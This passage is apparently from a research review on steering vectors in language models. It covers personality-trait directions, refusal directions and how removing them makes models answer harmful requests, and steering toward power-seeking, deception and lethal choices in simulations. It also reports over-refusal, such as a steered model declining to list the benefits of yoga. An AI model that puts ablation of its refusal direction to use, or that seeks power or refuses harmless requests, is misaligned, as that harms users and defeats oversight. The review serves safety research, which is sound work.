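Geometry may still contribute to the interference, because full orthonormalisation removes less overlap than it seems to. Suppose two trait vectors are 60° apart. The method turns each of them 15° away from the other, so the new vectors are at right angles. But each new vector is only 75° from the other trait's original direction (a cosine of 0.26). If later layers still read the second trait along its original direction, steering with the first new vector will still affect that trait.

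In Llama, the remaining overlap can be estimated from each new vector's cosine of 0.83 to 0.94 with its own original. This implies a typical cosine of 0.17 to 0.28 with each of the other four originals, because with this method the squares of a new vector's cosines with the five originals add up to 1. The steering method may have added more overlap, because it projects the vectors into a smaller subspace before using them. If that subspace had fewer than five dimensions and the projection came after orthonormalisation, the five vectors that reached the model can't all have been at right angles to each other.

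The earlier paper justified the projection by finding that three principal components explained 93–96% of the variance among the five vectors. The top three would explain at least 75% for any five vectors, because subtracting the mean leaves at most four components. The first component is better evidence of overlap, since it explained 50–56%, compared with 25% if the variance were evenly spread.

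Each behavioural effect also seems to rest on only eight to ten questions, all written to reveal the steered trait. The scores are all multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, matching the number of questionnaire items for the steered trait. A judge rating neuroticism from answers about openness has to rely on general tone. The side effects follow a pattern of general approval, with steering for openness raising conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowering neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as movement along a broader social axis in the model, but a judge who forms one overall impression of each answer would produce much the same pattern.

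Orthogonalising also seemed to make Llama less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 under positive steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 under negative steering. For extraversion, soft whitening lowered it from 4.9 to 3.8 and from 4.3 to 3.6, respectively. The researchers think the procedure removes shared components the model needs to write well. But the loss may have another cause, because fluency for openness fell just as far under selective projection, which left cosines of up to 0.47, and the figures for the original vectors came from the earlier paper.

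### Vectors that add up

Feng and colleagues applied Anthropic's persona-vector recipe to Qwen2.5-7B and extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. The calm and dependable vectors had a cosine of 0.75, outgoing and careless 0.64, nervous and careless 0.60, and calm and careless −0.71. These values don't fit very well with their description of personality traits as "approximately orthogonal" directions.

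The behavioural evidence for independence is better. Steering with the nervous vector at strength 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The side effect was 18% of the intended effect, compared with 24% at strength 1, even though the researchers chose the pair for its high cosine similarity. In another test, they held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector. Agreeableness changed by about 5.3 points per unit of strength and extraversion by 0.6.

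Side effects also added up predictably. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by exactly the sum, 8.4. This is only one combination at one strength, but if the pattern holds generally, a developer could measure each vector's side effects once and predict those of a combination, even when the vectors overlap.

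Feng and colleagues also measured whether these vectors weakened refusal. They gave the steered model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and recorded the attack success rate. Without steering, the rate was 25.3%.

| Vector (strength 1) | Trait score, before and after | Change in attack success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 → 88.4 | +4.5 |
| Careless | 2.8 → 83.8 | +3.8 |
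| Outgoing | 45.4 → 85.0 | +1.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 → 12.6 | +0.6 |
| Calm | 96.1 → 96.6 | −0.3 |
| Dependable | 93.5 → 93.7 | −0.4 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 → 95.9 | −1.2 |
| Solitary | 30.5 → 46.3 | −1.3 |
| Nervous | 13.0 → 45.6 | −4.2 |
| Consistent | 51.1 → 69.2 | −4.8 |

These changes are small. Even with all 520 AdvBench prompts, the difference between two independent rates near 25% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The openness result looks most credible because its inventive and consistent ends moved the rate in opposite directions by similar amounts. The size of the personality change did not reliably predict the size of the safety effect. Carelessness rose by 81 points and inventiveness by only 25, but inventiveness harmed safety slightly more.

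### Thirteen traits, including deception

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 13 traits, including deception, evil, sycophancy, humour and empathy. Most pairs had small cosines, and the few large ones were between traits with related meanings, such as deception and dishonesty (0.76) or honesty and dishonesty (−0.52). This is mild evidence against the strong claim, because the dangerous traits in the set didn't overlap heavily with benign traits of unrelated meaning.

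But Ghasemi and colleagues averaged these cosines over every layer, which can hide overlap. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.4 in early layers and −0.4 in late ones, their average is zero. This may well matter, because they found that some pairs of vectors for tone of voice ranged from nearly orthogonal to strongly opposed across layers. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45, and the casual and empathetic tones had 0.46.

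The traits also weren't easy to combine, even though their directions were mostly distinct. Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, alone and in combination, with a judge scoring each target trait from 0 to 10. Adding one steering vector raised the target's score by 1.26 on average. Adding two raised each target's score by 0.74 on average, and adding three by 0.41. Part of the decline may come from limiting the total steering strength to keep the text coherent.

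### Three parts of empathy

Closely related traits should be the hardest to separate. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, divided empathy into emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern), interpretations (showing understanding of the person's situation) and explorations (asking about it). They made a vector for each part from human replies to people seeking support online, then used the vectors to steer three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at layer 15. A trained classifier scored each part from 0 to 2.

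Across the three models, emotional reactions and explorations were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. Interpretations had negative cosines with both, from −0.25 to −0.32 with emotional reactions and from −0.45 to −0.53 with explorations. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards explorations raised its exploration score by 0.57 but lowered its emotional reactions score by 0.225. This was one of the largest side effects, even though the two directions were nearly orthogonal. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions took the place of words of sympathy. If so, two behaviours can interfere because they compete for space in an answer, regardless of the angle between their directions.

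The researchers then residualised the vectors, subtracting from each one whatever the other two could account for. This is stricter than the full orthonormalisation of the Big Five because it puts each new vector at right angles to the *original* directions of the others. It can also reverse the sign of the cosine between two vectors. In the 60° example, each vector has to turn 30° to reach a right angle with the other's original direction, so the new vectors end up 120° apart and their cosine changes from 0.5 to −0.5. In Llama, the cosine between explorations and interpretations similarly went from −0.45 to +0.45. This flip follows from the algebra and isn't evidence that the two parts resist separation.

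The residualised vectors kept 86–95% of their original length, and the researchers rescaled them to full length before steering. In Llama, steering for emotional reactions worked about as well as with the original vector. Steering for explorations kept 84% of its original effect, and steering for interpretations kept only 50%. The small part that the interpretation vector shared with the others therefore accounted for much of its effect on behaviour.

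Removing all overlap would address only one of the ways traits can move together. Ha and colleagues also told the models to play various characters. Playing a "cynical person" lowered the score for emotional reactions by up to 0.74. Across characters, however, the subspace spanned by the three empathy vectors captured on average only about 3% of the squared change in activations. That is roughly 40 times what a random three-dimensional subspace would capture, but nearly all of the change still lies outside the empathy subspace.

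### Why the results differ

Part of the overlap comes from the examples used to extract the vectors. If replies that ask questions also tend to offer less interpretation, the exploration vector will point partly away from interpretation. Ha and colleagues tested this in Llama by choosing examples so that replies high and low on one part of empathy had the same mix of scores on the other two. The cosine between explorations and interpretations moved from −0.41 to −0.14, and that between emotional reactions and interpretations from −0.40 to −0.12. Exploration steering now reduced emotional reactions by 0.05 instead of 0.12, and the vectors still worked on their targets. This was a single run on one model, but it suggests that much of the measured overlap came from the data.

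Contrasting prompts can create another kind of overlap. The assistant is calm and dependable by default. In Feng and colleagues' work, it scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable before any steering. The vectors for both traits therefore compare the usual assistant with an assistant playing an unusual role. A shared component for "playing a role" could explain part of the 0.75 cosine between them, and part of the overlap between nervous and careless. Nobody has tested this explanation on these vectors, but it would matter for dangerous traits because evil and deceptive answers also depart from the assistant's normal character.

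The choice of judge can change the size of an effect by a factor of ten. Steering Llama towards interpretations raised the trained classifier's score by 0.32 but GPT-5-mini's score by only 0.03. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered answers 1.875 out of 2, which left little room for the score to rise. Feng and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. This supports the judge's scores for target traits but doesn't directly test its scores for side effects.

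Steering strength probably explains some of the gap between the two estimates for agreeableness and extraversion. Bhandari and colleagues moved agreeableness by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Feng and colleagues moved it only from 85 to 98 out of 100, in a model that was already very agreeable. But stronger steering doesn't always make side effects larger relative to the intended effect. The relative effect of nervousness on carelessness was smaller at strength 2 than at strength 1.

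Some overlap would remain even with ideal methods, because certain traits appear together in what people write. Feng and colleagues attribute the link between calmness and dependability to a cultural stereotype, and the link between nervousness and carelessness to descriptions of anxious people losing concentration.

### What would count as more entangled

How much overlap counts as unusual depends on the experiment. Suppose a deception vector changed the average benign trait by half as much as it changed deception. That overlap would look unusually small in the Big Five experiment on Llama but unusually large in Feng and colleagues' experiments. To count as unusually entangled, a safety-critical disposition therefore has to cause larger side effects than benign traits do in the same matched experiment.

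A test for entanglement should compare deception with many traits unrelated to it in meaning, such as extraversion. A striking result for one pair would not be enough, because side effects among the Big Five ranged from 13% to just over 100% of the intended effect. A high cosine between deception and dishonesty would not be enough either, because they are almost the same trait.

The benign traits should also include some that an assistant doesn't normally show. Carelessness is a good candidate because the unsteered model scored only 2.8 on it. If deception overlaps with other traits no more than carelessness does, the overlap may only reflect how far deception is from the assistant's usual character.

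A dangerous trait can also look well separated merely because its vector doesn't work. Ghasemi and colleagues found that deception and evil resist steering by addition. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the self-interested vector raised its own trait by less than 5 points and the attack success rate by only 0.6 points. They took the second result as a sign that safety training protects the model, but a vector that hardly makes a model more selfish can't show what a more selfish model would do. The resistance to steering may not be general, since their vector for antagonism reached 4.75 out of 5 in Llama-3-8B on a different test.

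## Refusal: one direction, several, or a region

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other safety behaviour. Adding a refusal vector makes a model decline requests it would normally answer, whereas adding a vector for deception or selfishness may hardly change the model. Refusal is therefore a good case for testing whether a safety behaviour has a single location in activation space, and whether that location overlaps with harmless behaviour.

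### The single-direction result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer for each formatting token between the request and the answer. This gave them a set of candidate directions, from which they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples while changing little else.

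The researchers then removed the direction from every layer and token, and the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, and many readers took this to mean that safety training rests on one fragile mechanism.

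The direction also looked fairly separate from the models' other abilities. Removing it changed most scores for general knowledge, science and mathematics by less than the margin of error. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy on it fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

Calling the direction "necessary" for refusal may be too strong, because the effect of removing it varied between models. On a second set of harmful requests, with each model's default system prompt in place, the attack success rate was 78–84% for three Qwen models but 4–23% for three Llama-2 models. The Llama-2 rates were much higher without a system prompt, so a system prompt can apparently sustain refusal after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger"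 instead of refusal, which fits the answer about yoga.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They adjusted a vector step by step until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. On average, these directions did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores than difference-in-means directions. Part of the side effect in the 2024 work therefore came from how researchers extracted the direction, and refusal is less entangled with truthfulness than that work suggested.

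The same search turned up whole regions of working directions. A concept cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to each other, as long as none has a negative weight:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. It excludes negative weights because they would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

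A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose later layers read refusal along a single direction $r$, which runs down the middle of a five-dimensional cone and has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each edge. Adding enough of any edge will then cause refusal. But deleting a direction whose cosine with $r$ is $c$, from an activation that lies along $r$, leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the reading, which is 80% for one edge of this cone. Successful removal is therefore better evidence of several mechanisms than successful addition, though losing 20% of the signal might be enough to stop a model from refusing if it was already close to its threshold.

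### Why right angles are not enough

Two directions that are orthogonal at one layer can still interfere with each other in later ones, as happens with refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other's presence in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$,

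$$\cos(h_\ell, \lambda) = \cos(h_\ell^{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, \mu) = \cos(h_\ell^{-\lambda}, \mu),$$

where $h_\ell^{-\mu}$ is the activation when the researcher removes $\mu$ throughout the model. Orthogonality depends only on the two vectors. Representational independence also depends on everything the model computes from them, so it catches links that arise in the nonlinear steps between layers. Overlapping directions will usually fail as well, because deleting one immediately changes the reading of the other.

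With this criterion added, the search still found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the others. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, but all were more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect, which suggests that the independent directions contribute separately.

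The researchers measured independence only at the last token of harmful instructions, so it may not hold elsewhere. They also trained every direction towards the same sample answers, which they had generated with the original difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have favoured directions that imitate the original direction's effects.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of requests that models decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each category from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones.

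In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between different categories' refusal directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. The categories formed two clusters. The average cosine was 0.71 among the seven categories about safety and content policy, and 0.64 among the four about the model's limits or unclear requests. The average between the clusters was 0.42.

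Some of this similarity may be an artefact, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts as their baseline. If three group averages lie equally far from a common centre in perpendicular directions, subtracting one of them from the other two gives vectors with a cosine of exactly 0.5. The one category with its own benign prompts, which came from a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), had some of the lowest cosines in the set.

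Steering along any of the directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The headline comparison is weak evidence for this, because it used a strength at which Gemma refused almost everything. At a moderate strength of 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. But the directions look alike again when compared at strengths that give similar over-refusal:

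| Direction | Steering strength | Refusal where warranted | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Over-refusal test | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The directions for the over-refusal test and for requests beyond the model's abilities have a cosine similarity of only 0.10, yet their rows are almost the same, except that the second direction needs about twice the strength.

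The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the "treating the model as a person" direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. Every refusal in a sample of 25 for that direction cited a lack of ability. In the other two models, however, the same category's direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

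Joad and colleagues explain the shared effect with sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered. Nearly 900 of the top 1,000 features appeared in all 11 lists. A smaller group was specific to one or a few categories, such as features for harassment or for requests to draw a picture. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of mostly the same features, with the shared ones pushing the model towards refusing and the specific ones shaping what it says. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features produced the same trade-off.

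The size of the core is uncertain because lists of 1,000 features may include many that rarely fire. The meaning of the shared features is also unclear. GPT-4 labelled one of them as detecting requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as detecting unsupported media formats when given examples from only one dataset.

Removal gave messier results than steering. In Gemma, removing any one of ten of the 11 category directions eliminated at most 4% of refusals across a pooled test set, and removing the other eliminated 14%. This is compatible with a shared core. If category directions overlap only through the core, and all to the same extent, a cosine of 0.55 between them means that deleting one leaves 45% of the core's signal. When steering, a researcher can compensate for partial overlap by adding more of the vector, but deleting a vector a second time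 has no further effect.

The case for a shared core rests mainly on steering, because the results for eliminating refusals depend heavily on how prompts are chosen. Two Gemma directions built from the same dataset, with different rules for selecting prompts, eliminated 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals. In its main results, the paper reports that a direction built from all 11 categories eliminated 81% of Gemma's refusals, which would be strong evidence for a core. However, the appendix lists that figure under a different method of choosing prompts, and gives an average of 46% for an even mixture of the categories.

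### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used more carefully matched prompts to compare three reasons for not answering: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or the request is harmful. The prompts in each pair share a template and differ only in the part that gives the reason not to answer. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous when the year is removed. They replaced real entities with fictional ones to create questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and replaced harmful actions and objects with benign ones to create harmless versions of harmful requests.

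They computed an "abstention direction" for each reason for abstaining from 64 pairs. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding a direction generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosines were 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, 0.19 between ignorance and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random vectors in this model would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

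These overlaps are real but far smaller than those in Gemma. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the matched prompts remove differences in source and style, and each direction has its own baseline. The matched prompts also produced vectors that steered more strongly than those from unmatched datasets, so the low cosines don't reflect weaker vectors.

Although the overlaps were small, the effects on behaviour were substantial. In one example, the researchers subtracted the harm direction while the model answered a question about a nonexistent film character. The model had expressed uncertainty before the change, but afterwards it confidently named an actress. An intervention that weakens refusal of harmful requests can therefore also weaken a model's expression of uncertainty, which is a form of honesty.

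Steering along the ignorance or harm direction changed abstention for both of the other reasons, while steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention due to ignorance but not harm. Cosine can't account for this asymmetry, as with the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured. The ambiguity direction may be poorer, because ambiguous and clear questions were not well separated in the model's activations. The unsteered model also refused every harmful test prompt, so steering that weakened refusal without reversing it would seem to have no effect.

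Itai and colleagues also describe work by Son and colleagues (2026) on two kinds of refusal, those caused by a lack of knowledge and those caused by a harmful request. In three models, the directions for the two kinds shared a dominant component, and the parts specific to each appeared mainly in late layers. Probes trained on safety refusals transferred better to refusals from lack of knowledge than the reverse.

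### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The standard refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Harmfulness and refusal change together in this comparison, so the direction could represent either. Joad and colleagues separated the two in Gemma by also collecting harmful requests that the model answered and benign ones that it refused.

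If one direction controlled all refusals, the difference between benign requests the model refused and those it answered should lie along the standard refusal direction. In a large pool of prompts, the cosine between that difference and the standard direction was only about 0.1. The direction for benign refusals was less reproducible, with a cosine of 0.77 between halves of the data, but that much noise would reduce a true cosine by only about a sixth. On a test whose benign prompts deliberately sound dangerous, however, the cosine between the two directions was 0.53. Plausibly, the standard direction largely tracks perceived harm, which causes some mistaken refusals but not others.

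*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarizes a similar split of the process by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model past its safeguards, had suppressed its refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial string reduced the refusal direction in a small Qwen model almost to the level for harmless requests, and they note that earlier work had found little change in the representation of harmfulness under such attacks. Both results are consistent with harmfulness and refusal being separate.

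Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, divide refusal into three stages, in which the model detects harm, builds up a refusal signal, and expresses that signal in late layers. When they added a vector for a "compliant" persona at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, though 56% of the responses were incoherent and only 42% complied. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18. Removing the persona component two layers later brought refusals back to 86%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

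Zhong and Li's experiment shows that adding a vector late in the model, at layer 20, can block refusal. Because the vector can't affect anything the model computed earlier, the experiment doesn't show where a persona acts when it arises from the conversation. It therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that persona controls whether a model expresses a refusal it has already computed. The vector was also three times as long as a reference persona vector, so even a small negative overlap with the refusal signal could have directly cancelled part of that signal.

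### Harm features and language

Safety behaviour can also overlap with a property unrelated to refusal. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined three models in eight languages. At each layer, they picked the five autoencoder features most associated with harmful responses and the five most associated with the language of the prompt. They call the first group a sign of "harm detection", but they selected those features by whether the model then gave a harmful answer. The features may therefore reflect the decision to comply more than the recognition of harm.

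For each harm feature, the researchers took the highest cosine with any of the language features, then averaged these values. In late layers, the average was about 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only around 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B. Taking the highest of five cosines inflates these averages, but it does so for every model.

Suppressing the harm features for Hindi prompts reduced harmful answers in all three models, but the side effects varied with the overlap. Llama and Qwen, where the overlap at the chosen layers was above 0.5, also often stopped answering in Hindi. Gemma, with an overlap of 0.04, continued to use Hindi.

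In a second experiment, the researchers suppressed Vietnamese features for harmless responses and replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones.

| Model | Cosine between Vietnamese and Chinese features | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 5.1 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 61.3 |

Geometric entanglement would predict this ordering. The result is better support for the geometric explanation than the weak link Ong and colleagues found between cosine similarity and side effects. But the experiment covered only three models, and Qwen's features also overlapped heavily with those for language itself, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of overlap.

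Choosing safety features at right angles to language features kept the answers in Vietnamese, but the relative reduction in harmful responses fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. Similarly, subtracting empathy's overlap with related traits halved the effect of one vector. Gemma's low overlap suggests that this kind of entanglement depends on how a model was built or trained and isn't a general feature of safety behaviour.

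### Different directions, shared function

Admitting ignorance and asking for clarification are benign behaviours, so the work on types of refusal allows a small test of the strong claim. In Gemma, the average cosine between safety refusals and the four benign kinds was 0.42, lower than the 0.64 among the benign kinds. In Qwen3-4B, the average cosine between the harm direction and the directions for ambiguity and ignorance was 0.14, and the cosine between those two directions was 0.16. Neither result suggests that safety refusals are unusually entangled with benign behaviour. However, the test is narrow because all of these behaviours are ways of not answering, and none involves a personality trait such as warmth.

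A low cosine with a refusal direction is weak evidence that a vector leaves refusal unchanged. Two nearly orthogonal directions can both make a model refuse, because later layers turn different internal signals into the same behaviour. A benign trait vector could be orthogonal to the standard refusal direction and still overlap with another one, or affect refusal at a later stage. This may partly explain why Ong and colleagues found that cosine with a single refusal direction didn't predict a vector's effect on refusal. It is also relevant to steering vectors that weaken refusal by accident. A better check would measure a vector's overlap with a set of refusal directions, test for representational independence, and then count how often the steered model refuses.

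## Directions for power-seeking, deception and resistance to oversight

Power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown are harder to study than refusal. Almost any harmful request will make a chat model refuse, but a well-trained model seldom shows these other behaviors in ordinary conversation. Researchers usually get examples by telling the model to play a role, giving it multiple-choice questions or fine-tuning a copy to misbehave. The resulting directions may represent the role or the answer and be only weak evidence of how the model tends to act.

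Most of the available work measures how a model answers questions about a disposition, such as whether it picks "accept the shutdown" from two written options. The model's behavior across many situations in which nobody has asked about the trait would be better evidence.

### Why these traits might be harder to isolate

There are at least four reasons to expect trouble.

1. **Safety training pushes on many dangerous traits at once.** If the same training discourages deception, manipulation and power-seeking, the model may learn one shared change that covers them all. The traits should then rise and fall together.
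2. **Models refuse to act them out.** The contrast between showing a trait and not showing it then becomes partly a contrast between complying and refusing.
3. **They depend on context.** If a model misbehaves only when unobserved, ordinary prompts contain no examples of the behaviour, and a direction found by comparing the two situations may just represent "nobody is watching".
4. **They draw on abilities that cooperation also needs.** Deceiving people requires keeping track of what they believe, and so does explaining something to them. Removing the disposition might damage the ability.

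Because of how researchers extract vectors, refusals would make these traits look entangled even if the model stored them separately. Shared training would mainly tie dangerous traits to one another, which is not quite the strong claim that they are entangled with benign traits. But it could also tie them to the calm, dependable manner that the same training rewards.

### Deception and power-seeking are easy to steer

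Bas and Novak ran the broadest test of whether these directions work, covering 50 behaviours, and they list deception and power-seeking among the most steerable. Steering had the largest advantage over instructing the model for hallucination (more than 60 points out of 100), power-seeking and sycophancy. Bas and Novak infer that misaligned behaviours have distinct, coherent representations. This counts against at least the version of the hypothesis that says dangerous dispositions lack a usable direction.

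However, the comparison with prompting may overstate how well steering works for dangerous traits, because a model told to seek power may refuse or comply only partly, which leaves steering more room to improve on prompting. As a group, misaligned behaviours scored about 20 points lower under steering than personality traits did, and steering improved on prompting by less.

Being able to steer a trait also doesn't show that it is separable from other traits. Bas and Novak scored each answer for the target trait, coherence and relevance, but not for the other 49 behaviours. Average relevance was 44 under steering and about 80 under prompting, so the vectors clearly changed more than their targets. The trait scores also measure how strongly a written answer expresses a trait, so a high score for power-seeking doesn't mean the model tried to gain power.

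### Do dangerous traits move together?

If safety training had linked these traits, strengthening one should strengthen the others. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model answered 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. Berg and Lulla then picked the three autoencoder features that best distinguished the manipulative answers from the kind ones, labeled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

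Strengthening all three features raised the model's average score on 12 short scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale where 5 is the most antisocial. Its score for willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. But its scores stayed at 1 on the two scenarios about deception, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Its choices in a game where it could send honest or misleading messages didn't change either.

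The game is weak evidence, because even an instruction to be "deeply Machiavellian" didn't change the model's choices in it. The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because the model's answers to them could change and steering still didn't change them. The same instruction raised the average over all 12 scenarios to 4.83, which is possible only if those two averaged at least 4.

Even so, two scenarios are weak evidence that exploitation is separate from deception, and some of the other results suggest that they overlap. The steered model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding persist and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, both of which most people would call deceptive. The narrower conclusion is that some forms of dishonesty didn't change along with exploitation. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has made honesty especially robust, which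 would mean that it affects some dangerous traits more strongly than others.

The three features also had different effects. The one for acting without consequences increased aggression and callousness, while the one for manipulation mainly increased exploitation. The effects were roughly additive, since the separate increases add up to 0.85 and the combined increase was 0.77. Berg and Lulla report that the combined effect exceeded the sum, which is inconsistent with these figures from their paper.

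All these scores come from single-digit answers to questions about hypothetical conduct. That matters because steering can change how a model describes itself without changing even its hypothetical choices. In the same experiment, when Berg and Lulla instead chose features by searching feature labels for words such as "narcissistic", steering raised the model's ratings of its own dark traits from 2.56 to 2.96 but didn't make its choices in the scenarios any darker.

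An independent researcher tried to separate power-seeking from general misalignment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character at work. A second model had filtered out openly malicious examples. After training, the model scored 54 out of 100 for power-seeking and 46 for overt misalignment in written answers to planning, allocation and shutdown scenarios. It had scored low on both before training. The researcher concluded that the two traits are distinct, but misalignment also rose substantially, and an eight-point gap between scores from two different rubrics doesn't show that the traits are separate inside the model.

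The researcher also subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's to get a power-seeking vector. Adding this vector to the original model at its natural strength had little effect, but adding it at three or five times that strength produced clear power-seeking, so a direction can carry some of the change from fine-tuning. But the vector includes everything that fine-tuning altered, so it provides little evidence about how separate power-seeking is from other traits.

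### The "automated grading" direction

Steering a model along a single direction can strengthen some dangerous traits and weaken others. One research team built a direction in Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts that differed in whether a script would verify the answer or a human would evaluate it. Steering toward the automated grader made the model more likely to take lethal action in a simulated workplace. In text adventure games, the same steering made the model seek more power and do more physical harm, but deceive and manipulate less. These tests record choices in simulated situations, so they come closer to measuring dispositions than questionnaires do.

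The team also asked open-ended personality questions, and steering toward the automated grader made the model's answers less agreeable. Another researcher ran a similar personality test, with a random vector of the same length as a control. The grading vector lowered agreeableness from 77 to 62 out of 100 and raised power-seeking from 19 to 33, while the scores with the random vector were 78 and 24. Resistance to shutdown didn't change, though it probably would have if these traits were all part of a single "misalignment" bundle.

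The grading direction was also almost exactly orthogonal to a ruthless-versus-ethical direction (cosine 0.018). Its effects on violence and power-seeking are therefore an example of functional entanglement with almost no geometric entanglement, at least with the ruthless-versus-ethical direction. The grading direction did overlap with a mechanical-versus-warm style direction (cosine 0.34), so a change in general manner may explain part of the effect.

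The prompts mixed up who grades the answer with what the grader rewards. When the second researcher separated them, the part for a machine grader raised power-seeking to 42, while the part for rewarding correctness lowered it to 13. The results for violence are also noisy. At the higher steering strength, the model killed in 84% of runs with the original vector, compared with 36% when a random vector was added and 54% when the same random vector was subtracted. It would be premature to call the original vector a direction for awareness of grading.

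These experiments suggest that safety training has not made dangerous traits inseparable from one another. Safety training did not create the directions either, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable vectors for evil and sycophancy very early in a model's initial training. It could still have changed how much the directions overlap, but testing that would require comparing the same pairs of traits before and after safety training.

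### When a model won't act the part

Refusal interferes with extraction in some models. In Zeng and colleagues' audit of 53 traits in two models, the standard method worked for "evil" in Qwen3-8B, but gpt-oss-20b's refusals forced them to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant. They classed few traits as "intractable", meaning that either the standard method produced no usable examples, or the unsteered model scored below 70 out of 100 and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points.

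Fine-tuning had made the variant prioritize completing requests over honesty and consent. The variant's vector raised the unmodified model's average evil score to 61.6 at the best setting. The standard deviation was 44, so some answers were probably very evil and others barely evil. The remaining refusals began in the model's written reasoning, where it wrote that it was heading toward harmful content and then changed course.

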